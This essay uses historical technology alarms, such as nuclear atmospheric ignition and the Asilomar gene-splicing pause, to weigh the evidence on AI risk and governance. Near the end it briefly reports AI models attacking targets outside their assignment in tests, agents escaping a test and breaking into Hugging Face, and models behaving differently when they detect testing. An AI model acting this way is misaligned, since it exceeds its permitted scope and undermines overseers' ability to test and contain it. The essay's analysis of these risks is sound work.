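None of these counts was designed to cover fears that a technology would wreck society as a whole. A member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, proposed spending up to $20,000 on researchers who would compile a spreadsheet of such warnings within about two months. For each warning, they would record whether it came from people building the technology, whether there were several such people, and whether the argument could have withstood scrutiny at the time. The proposer had asked several people in AI safety, and none knew of such a dataset. The counts by Mazur and by Hansen and Tickner are the nearest substitutes.

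The proposed variables would distinguish engineers' warnings about their own inventions from newspaper columnists' complaints about bicycles. Scoring old arguments fairly would be difficult, though, because anyone reading a warning about bicycles already knows how bicycles turned out. The proposer also wanted to use the dataset to answer sceptics of AI risk. A compiler with that aim would need to set the rules for including cases before looking at any outcomes.

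Molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would test the idea better than bicycles. In the early 2000s some technically trained people feared it could lead to arms races or to "grey goo", a mass of machines that copy themselves out of control. Around 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, expected the technology within about ten years and wanted a single international body to control its development. The engineering proved far too hard, and the feared machines do not exist.

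A sceptic can fairly point out that the reasoning and some of the people were the same as in today's warnings about AI. The forecast of when the machines would arrive was badly wrong. But since nobody built them, the episode is no evidence of whether they would have been safe. A dataset would need another column for whether the feared technology arrived, and a technology that never did should not count as one that people feared and then used without disaster.

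### Has AI always been oversold?

Very capable AI may also fail to arrive. People who expect this often say that researchers have been promising human-level machines since the 1950s. Muehlhauser (2016) checked that history for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, by finding the original forecasts and reading them in context.

Some early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years for one to beat the reigning champion. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

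Other famous examples are weaker than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as saying in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the reporter misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

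Surveys of ordinary researchers found more cautious views. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

Muehlhauser concludes that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues that inflated expectations could end in disaster for the field.

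So "always oversold" is an exaggeration. Muehlhauser warns against drawing firm conclusions in either direction from the collected forecasts, since 46 of the 65 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and the people one blogger interviewed. His study also predates today's chatbots and cannot show whether current forecasts are too high or too low.

The history is a reason to distrust confident predictions of when AI will gain an ability. It is much weaker evidence that AI will never gain the predicted abilities, because computers did become better than people at chess. The predictions were about what AI would be able to do, so their failure is little evidence of how dangerous AI would be if it did become that capable.

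### What an alarm is worth as evidence

How much an alarm should worry anyone depends on how often dangerous technologies cause alarm and how often safe ones do. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 new technologies (5%) are seriously dangerous, and that 40 of those 50 (80%) cause public alarm. The table shows what happens as more of the 950 safe ones cause alarm too.

| Share of safe technologies that cause alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger without one |
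|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 40 | 380 | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 40 | 760 | 5% | 5% |

In the middle row, about nine out of ten alarms are false, but an alarm still nearly doubles the probability that a technology is dangerous, from 5% to 9.5%. Ignoring alarms can therefore be a mistake even when most of them are false.

In the bottom row, people panic about safe and dangerous technologies equally often, so an alarm leaves the chance of danger at 5%. An alarm would be reassuring only if safe technologies caused alarm more often than dangerous ones. The bicycle, which was safe, did cause more alarm than radium, which was dangerous, but it would be strange if that were true in general.

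The existing counts cannot supply the real rates because they start from alarms and leave out safe technologies that frightened nobody, such as the character recognition used to sort mail. A researcher would also have to count those to find out how often safe technologies cause alarm. The answer probably also depends on who is alarmed. If engineers rarely warn that their own work could kill large numbers of people, such a warning belongs nearer the top row than a newspaper complaint. This is the best reason to build the proposed dataset.

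### Fifty feared technologies and no catastrophe

A sceptic might skip the question of alarms and argue directly from outcomes. Suppose someone lists 50 technologies that people feared, and none of them caused a global catastrophe. (The number is again invented.) The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen next time, given that it has happened s times in n trials:

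estimated chance = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no catastrophes in 50 trials, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 52, or about 1.9%, that the next trial will be a catastrophe. The rule adds 1 to the number of catastrophes and 2 to the number of trials because Laplace assumed that, before seeing any evidence, every possible rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. With no trials, it therefore gives 1 in 2.

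A record of 50 technologies with no catastrophes sets an upper limit on the likely rate of catastrophe, just as the absence of bone cancers among people with low radium intakes limits the likely rate of cancer. If each technology had a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of the 50 would cause one is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so the usual 95% upper bound on p is about 5.8%. Lowering that bound to 1% would require about 300 technologies with no catastrophes.

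A clean record of this length is evidence against the view that feared technologies usually end in catastrophe. But it is also compatible with a 1% or 2% chance of catastrophe, which most people would find alarming if the catastrophe were human extinction.

Both calculations assume that the 50 cases are comparable with AI and with each other, but a bicycle or a cheap novel could never have caused a global catastrophe. If only five of the 50 technologies could have done so, the relevant record is zero catastrophes in five cases. Laplace's rule then gives 1 in 7, and the upper bound rises to 45%.

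This is an example of the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone groups with a new case to estimate a probability, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. AI belongs to many sets, and their base rates differ. The table uses invented records for three of them.

| Reference class for AI | Outcome counted | Invented record | Laplace's estimate |
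|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that people feared | Global catastrophe | 0 of 50 | 1.9% |
| Technologies whose builders warned of mass deaths | Global catastrophe | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| Products sold widely before anyone tested for slow harm | Serious harm to users | 8 of 20 | 41% |

All three descriptions fit at least some AI systems. The last estimate is for a different question from the others, since many products can injure their users without threatening the world. The first two are for the same question but differ by a factor of seven, even though neither involves a single catastrophe.

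There is no formula for choosing the right class. A broad class contains plenty of cases, but most have little in common with AI, while a narrow class contains better matches but so few that Laplace's starting assumption largely determines the estimate. Bartha's test for analogies helps a little, because it groups cases by the features that cause the outcome. For someone who fears AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, the class would be earlier technologies that could make and carry out plans of their own. That class is more or less empty, and the rule's estimate of 1 in 2 for an empty class reflects only a lack of evidence.

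### Nobody can observe their own extinction

A list of past technologies also can't include one that caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to write the list. Suppose that each of 50 past technologies had carried a 10% risk of extinction. The chance of surviving all of them would have been 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Any survivors would look back on 50 feared technologies and no extinctions, just as they would if all 50 had been harmless.

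People disagree about whether a clean record is evidence about the risk of extinction. Some think it isn't, because everyone able to read the record was bound to find it clean. Others think the existence of readers is itself evidence. If each technology had carried a risk of 0.1% instead of 10%, humanity would have had a 95% chance of surviving, which is about 185 times its chance at the higher risk. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

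Leslie's example makes it hard to deny that survival is at least some evidence. How much weight it should get depends on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have not settled.

The dispute over survivorship matters less than it might seem, because survivors can observe disasters that kill millions without killing everyone. If past technologies had often carried a 10% risk of extinction, there would probably have been many such disasters, and historians could count them. Survivorship makes a clean record less reassuring in the few cases where extinction was possible, but it isn't evidence that the risk was high.

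### When one bet can end the game

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI on his blog, accepts that technology has on the whole been a very good bet for humanity. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization* he argues that this record does not justify risking everything on AI.

The title refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers. Under this rule, a gambler with probability p of winning an even-money bet stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of the money available, which is half if the chance of winning is 75%. A gambler who does this ten times and wins eight of the bets ends up with about six times the original sum. One who stakes everything each time has a 5.6% chance of winning all ten bets and ending up with 1,024 times the original sum, and a 94.4% chance of ending up with nothing. The average result of staking everything is nearly 58 times the original sum, but all of it comes from the rare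 case of ten wins.

Alexander applies this to technology. If people try ten things like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, some will die in accidents and everyone else will probably live in safety and abundance. If they try ten things like AI at the same odds, and a bad result means extinction, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance and a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of all dying.

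The even odds are an illustration, and they make a great deal of difference. With a 1% risk each time, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten such bets. There are other ways to resist the argument:

- Developers build AI in many steps and could stop or slow down if early systems went wrong, so it may be more like a series of small bets than one large one. This reply fails if the first serious mistake is also the last.
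- Refusing to develop AI is also a bet, because AI might help people survive some other threat.
- The Kelly criterion is designed for someone who wants money to grow over a long series of bets, and it is not obvious that a civilisation should value its future in the same way.

None of these replies restores the argument that AI must be safe because earlier technologies were. A long run of good results from risks with recoverable losses is poor evidence about whether to take a risk that could cause permanent catastrophe.

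### False alarms also cost lives

A false alarm can also do serious harm. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died. It resembled the flu of 1918–1919, which had killed at least 40 million people, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million Americans received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme. They stopped it because the vaccine appeared to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, with 107 cases and six deaths reported by mid-December.

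Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists believed and how many people could have died. But one adviser suggested a milder option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this, reportedly because its leading members thought distribution would take too long.

Hansen and Tickner also argue that governments can correct over-regulation quickly, but two of their own examples suggest otherwise. The US government withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, and regulators did not approve irradiation for spices until 1983. Congress dropped the warning label for saccharin only in 2000, 23 years after requiring it. Consumers had other sweeteners and other ways to keep food clean, so the harm was limited. People waiting for a medicine that AI might have helped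 discover could have no alternative.

Mazur adds that regulators who act on a false warning lose credibility, which makes it harder for them to deal with the next risk.

A comparison of the costs of both kinds of error has to include how well a precaution works. A precaution is worth taking if

chance of catastrophe × share of that chance removed × loss from a catastrophe > cost of the precaution

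Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A requirement to test AI models would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 1 unit, while a ban would remove nine-tenths and cost 50.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected saving from testing (cost 1) | Expected saving from a ban (cost 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9%, from 50 feared technologies | 1.9 | 17 |
| 14%, from five technologies whose builders warned of mass deaths | 14 | 129 |

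On these numbers, testing is worth its cost whichever reference class someone uses, but the ban is worth its cost only on the second estimate. People who agree about the history of technology and the cost of a ban could therefore still disagree about whether to have one, because they group AI with different things.

If no finite number can represent the loss of everyone, as some would say, then even the smallest risk of it would justify any precaution. Alexander himself shows where this leads by supposing that the first vaccination had a minute chance of creating a germ that killed everybody. He plainly does not think that people should have refused to try it. He also finds the idea of a world that never attempts to build AI depressing. His argument depends on the risk from AI being much larger than the risk from that first vaccination, and the evidence for that has to come from AI itself.

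## Nuclear weapons and gene splicing as precedents for AI

Nuclear weapons could cause a global disaster, and in the 1970s some biologists feared that gene splicing might too. Most of the other technologies on lists of past alarms never could have. In both cases, scientists doing the work raised the alarm before anyone had come to harm, which makes these cases closer to the current warnings about AI than bicycles or radium water. The physicists settled one of their fears mainly by calculation, and the biologists settled theirs mainly by experiment.

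### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb met in Berkeley, California, where Edward Teller raised the possibility that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that might heat the next layer of air enough for its nuclei to fuse too, and so on around the world. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, later called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and said Nazi rule would have been better than risking it, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

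In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in a report for Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists had designed the bomb. Very hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse. It loses energy because fast electrons give off radiation, which mostly escapes through the transparent air around it. The physicists compared the two rates:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

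If the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it and the reaction dies out. With a factor of 2, for instance, the air would lose twice as much energy as it gained.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they collided, and that all the energy released would stay in the same spot and keep the air hot. Even then, the air would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it at every temperature. The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, which they found disquieting. But heating enough air to the most worrying temperatures would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was planning. In such a large volume of hot air, the radiation would also pick up energy from electrons as it escaped, cooling the air faster.

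"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" a nuclear reaction to spread through the atmosphere. But it also said that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and it recommended further work. It warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide disaster through shock and radioactive contamination.

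*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, Konopinski had shown that the atmosphere could not ignite. It is therefore misleading to say the scientists went ahead while seriously betting on the end of the world. Enrico Fermi did reportedly take bets on whether the bomb would destroy just New Mexico or the entire world, but The Nuclear Secrecy Blog says people understood this as a joke. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, disliked the joke at first but later decided it had calmed people's nerves. Even so, the flash lasted so much longer than James Conant, the president of Harvard, expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Countries have since exploded about 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere without igniting it.

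Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The number is famous, but according to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe, nor any result from which to derive one.

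A safety factor above 1 means that ignition will not happen if the physics is right. The calculation cannot measure the remaining risk, which is that the physics is wrong. In 1954, Los Alamos designers expected another bomb to yield about six megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The ignition calculation was better protected against such errors because it used worst-case assumptions instead of best guesses.

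### Rutherford, Szilard and "moonshine"

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and set out to find a way to get power from atoms.

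Rutherford had been discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. These experiments waste energy because the nucleus repels protons, so hardly any cause a reaction. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which the nucleus does not repel because they have no electric charge. If atoms of some element released two neutrons whenever they absorbed one, the number of reactions could double at each step. By the 80th doubling, more than 10²⁴ atoms would be reacting at once, about as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium.

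Szilard had patented the chain reaction by 1934 and expected that it could make explosives. He offered the patent to the British War Office to keep it secret, but the War Office saw no need for secrecy, and the Admiralty took the patent instead. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, mistakenly reports that the War Office had accepted it by 1936.

People who worry about AI cite this story when experts call some future ability impossible. It shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible. But Szilard had not yet identified an element that would work, and chemists in Berlin did not discover that uranium splits until December 1938. Rutherford was also right about the method he had in mind. And people seldom retell dismissals that have held up so far, such as the doubts about molecular nanotechnology.

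When an expert calls something impossible, it helps to ask whether the argument rules out every method or only the known ones. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, but Rutherford's argument did not rule out using neutrons. Most claims that AI will never do something are more like Rutherford's, because they rest on the limits of current systems. Such an argument can be sound and still give little evidence about what a new method might do.

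### Control of the bomb and the lessons for AI

The fear of igniting the atmosphere led to no lasting rules, because the calculation indicated that it would not happen. Later efforts at regulation concerned what governments might do with working bombs. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

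In 2023, AI leaders and officials looked to these institutions as models for regulating AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested a version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power stations. The two models differ because the IAEA mainly checks that countries are not secretly making weapons, while the commission tries to prevent accidents. Elon Musk thought AI posed a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, but the size of the risk does not show which model would reduce it.

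Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists. Each work had to focus mainly on the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without properly examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations about AI. These criteria are sensible for a review of lessons, but they leave out people who dismiss the comparison in a page or two, so readers cannot tell from the 43 works how many researchers find the analogy useful.

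She sorted them into four problem areas:

| Problem area | Nuclear precedent | Lesson drawn for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early development | Wartime secrecy and the Baruch Plan | Secrets leak, but a shock can briefly make radical proposals possible | Most of the proposals failed |
| International security | Deterrence between the superpowers | Countries might hold back if rivals could sabotage their AI projects | AI has many uses and is not a single weapon |
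| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Track advanced chips as inspectors track uranium | Chips are harder to detect, and releasing a trained model gets around the controls |
| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power | Make developers show that risks are below a set limit | Models are opaque and safety goals can be unclear |

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI holds best for the scale of possible harm, the mix of peaceful and military uses, and the rivalry between countries. It is weakest on how regulators would monitor the technology. Nuclear material is physical, and governments controlled it from the start, but AI is software that changes quickly, and private companies lead its development. People also don't share a view of AI's danger as they did of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

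Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite these differences. In her view, nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, examples of what does not work, and evidence that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. She thinks it can do so even if AI is not much like a nuclear weapon.

She is right about the concepts, since a person can borrow the idea of deterrence and then explain how AI differs. But the warnings depend more than she allows on AI being similar to nuclear weapons. According to one study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. This is a warning about AI only if rival countries would see a similar proposal in the same way. When researchers conclude that inspectors cannot monitor AI as they monitor uranium, they take the question from nuclear history but learn the answer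 mostly from how software works.

Soviet spies obtained bomb secrets despite the tight security at Los Alamos. The philosopher Toby Ord infers that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and leave little time for it. AI development itself gives this lesson some support. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched an early version of Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and a lead can be that short even without theft.

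### The pause in gene splicing

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause cancer in animals, to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The next step would have been to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. The fear was that bacteria carrying cancer genes might escape and spread among people. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts that another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns about the plan, and that Berg consulted colleagues and decided not to go ahead.

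The next year Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard him asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy set up a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called on researchers to stop certain experiments until a conference could discuss them. Some scientists disagreed, but everyone complied.

The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, and included lawyers and journalists as well as scientists. It ended the pause and recommended four levels of precaution, stricter for experiments that seemed riskier, and a ban for now on the most dangerous ones. Laboratories would use protective equipment and procedures and, for some experiments, weakened bacteria that were not expected to survive outside. The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the research, made the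 resulting guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily.

The precautions turned out mostly unnecessary. Scientists learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed. In the late 1970s, government researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules as such evidence accumulated, and by 2015 they placed few limits on this research. However, scientists also discovered that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had believed.

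Katja Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. She asked whether Asilomar shared six features that made preparing for AI look unpromising. Several of her answers about AI need updating, so the last column of the table draws on events since she wrote.

| Feature | Gene splicing in 1975 | AI, according to Grace in 2015 | AI in 2026 |
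|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar danger | Partly | More so | Still so for the worst fears |
| Little concern among leading scientists | No, they led the effort | Largely yes | No, some have signed public warnings |
| Risk hard to assess | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for some abilities |
| Precautions useless if the danger is unreal | Mostly, but laboratory safety improved | Mixed | Mixed |
| Few chances to learn from mistakes | Yes | Yes | Some chances, from smaller incidents |
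| Danger at least 15 years away | No | Yes | Not for hacking |

Asilomar is therefore a better match for AI than it was when Grace wrote, though in other respects it is a worse one. Gene splicing was then a small field that depended on public money, whereas many of the leading AI developers are competing companies. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar would be harder today for these reasons. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held an AI conference at Asilomar itself. In 2023 it published the open letter calling for a six-month pause, but none of the leading developers paused in response.

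The biologists acted out of self-interest as well as goodwill. On the last night at Asilomar, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if their research injured somebody. His talk frightened the audience, which agreed on recommendations the next day. Many also hoped that regulating themselves would keep Congress from doing it. Accounts of Asilomar as a success for voluntary restraint should mention that the participants expected compulsory rules if they failed.

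### Whether Asilomar worked

The pause and the guidelines achieved their immediate aims, but it is much harder to say whether they would have prevented a disaster if the danger had been real. A moderate reduction in accidents offers little protection when a single accident would be catastrophic. Grace illustrates this with organisms that escape from a laboratory about once a month. Precautions that halve the rate would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month.

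Critics at the time also found fault with how the scientists made their decisions:

- The organisers did not plan to hold a vote. Participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly backed the recommendations, but the organisers edited the text afterwards.
- The conference excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that it considered only experiments that the participants wanted to do, and ignored commercial uses and misuse.
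- Scientists tended to think that their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had affected his own work.

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, objected from the other side. He had signed the call for a pause but soon changed his mind and voted against the organisers' document. He was right about the outcome, since the dangers proved almost non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether anyone should have known this in 1975. Grace points out that many supporters of the pause may have thought disaster was unlikely but still worth guarding against.

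The criticism about self-interest applies strongly to AI developers, since they write their own risk scales and use them to judge their own models. Public health experts also had little influence at Asilomar, even though they would have had to respond to any new disease.

### Looking for an ignition calculation or a containment test

An ignition calculation for AI would have to show that a feared chain of events must die out even on worst-case assumptions. The closest parallel is the fear that AI will help build better AI, which will help build still better AI. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to k further units. If k is 0.5, the total approaches twice the original improvement and then stops growing. If k is 1.1, each round is larger than the last, and the 50th round after the original improvement is about 117 times its size.

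Nobody knows the value of k or whether it would stay the same from one round to the next. The physicists could set a limit on fusion because they knew how big a nitrogen nucleus is and how fast electrons lose energy. AI researchers have no comparable laws for how much one research improvement helps with the next, so they cannot yet say what a worst-case assumption would be.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for whether AI is breaking with the pattern of earlier technologies. He asks whether:

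- simple trends still predict how well models perform
- AI systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight
- audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm
- shortages of computing power, energy and data still limit progress
- workplaces, schools and the law can adapt within years

The questions about self-improvement and shortages cover roughly what a calculation of k would need to include. But Makrehchi gives no number at which AI would fail a test, and most of the tests would reveal a break only after it had begun. The tests are useful for monitoring AI, but they do not provide the kind of advance assurance that Konopinski gave before Trinity.

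Some researchers in Hatz's review want to borrow a nuclear safety principle that would require developers to show that certain risks are below limits fixed beforehand. Compton said he had followed a similar rule. Testing can reveal common failures quickly. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, so ten independent runs would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem.

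Rare failures are far harder to rule out. By the rule of thumb that gave an upper limit on the risk from low radium intakes, it would take about a million runs without a failure to show that the failure happens fewer than three times in a million. Those runs would also have to resemble real use, and no number of them can directly test for a catastrophe that by definition involves the whole world.

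The containment experiment has a closer equivalent in AI, where developers and government testers put a model in a sealed environment and watch what it does, much as the biologists gave altered bacteria to mice. In 2023 Anthropic introduced safety levels loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and both systems match precautions to risk.

The parallel has limits. Test results for one strain of *E. coli* remained useful for years, but those for one AI model may not apply to its successor. Unlike bacteria, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. And containment can fail during the experiment, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

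The biologists also relied on containment, which does not suit most AI products. According to *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, the outlook that emerged from Asilomar equated keeping organisms contained with keeping people safe. This does not help with genetically modified crops, which farmers grow in the open. Developers likewise build chatbots for millions of people to use, and once they publish a model for anyone to download, they cannot recall the copies. Such products need monitoring after release as well as sealed tests beforehand.

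AI developers have some useful containment tests, but no equivalent of the calculation physicists made to check whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The biologists working on gene splicing relaxed their rules only after experiments justified it. To follow their example, AI developers would need to publish the evidence for relaxing each of their own rules, including evidence about the new model, rather than just point to the absence of disaster so far.

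### How a comparison favours a policy

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons favours arms control, comparing it with gene splicing favours pauses and containment, and comparing it with a toxic chemical favours limits on exposure. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 ways of describing AI and the concerns each one highlights. "Critical strategic asset" leads people to think about rivalry between countries, and "tool" about reliability. "Black box" draws attention to the lack of accountability, but it can also hide the decisions people made when designing the system.

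One of Maas's examples concerns the publication of AI models that people might misuse. Those who see AI as an open science expect researchers to share their findings. Others compare AI with computer security, where publishing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders repair it. Maas warns that neither comparison may fit. Unlike a software flaw, people's willingness to believe a convincing fake can't be patched quickly.

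He adds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This may be true of a label such as "frontier model", but an analogy offered as a reason to expect harm can be wrong, because the cause of harm in the earlier case may be missing from AI. The Rockefeller Foundation more usefully points out that proposals such as "an FDA for AI" emphasise some features of the technology and obscure others. The FDA reviews a drug for particular uses before it goes on sale, while a chatbot has no fixed list of uses.

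Makrehchi uses three comparisons to try to avoid depending on a single one. The first treats AI as a risk like nuclear technology and supports outside audits and export controls. The second treats it as a transformation like the Industrial Revolution and supports retraining, wage insurance and competition policy. The third treats it as a continuation of personal computing, the internet and mobile phones, and suggests that users will have wide access and face growing threats to privacy, with a few companies controlling production. He considers the three views complementary.

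Using several analogies together works until they support opposite policies. The comparison with computing makes freely available models look like a useful check on large companies, while the nuclear comparison makes them look like a dangerous technology that anyone can copy. A government deciding whether to allow a model's release cannot follow both, so it has to find out what the model can do and how much harm that could cause. Makrehchi is also reassured that societies eventually absorbed every past upheaval, but that record could not include a disaster that nobody survived.

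Experiments suggest that such framing influences opinion, though perhaps not by much. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more than those who read about it as a "virus", but most of the second group still preferred law-and-order measures. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, reports an experiment in a nationally representative online survey. Asked about developing, funding and banning AI, people who had read a description of it as social progress were more supportive than those who had read one comparing it to Pandora's box. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, had no effect by themselves, although they changed the effect of the text. Because Pandora's box is a myth, the experiment cannot show whether a comparison with the atomic bomb or Asilomar would have had as large an effect.
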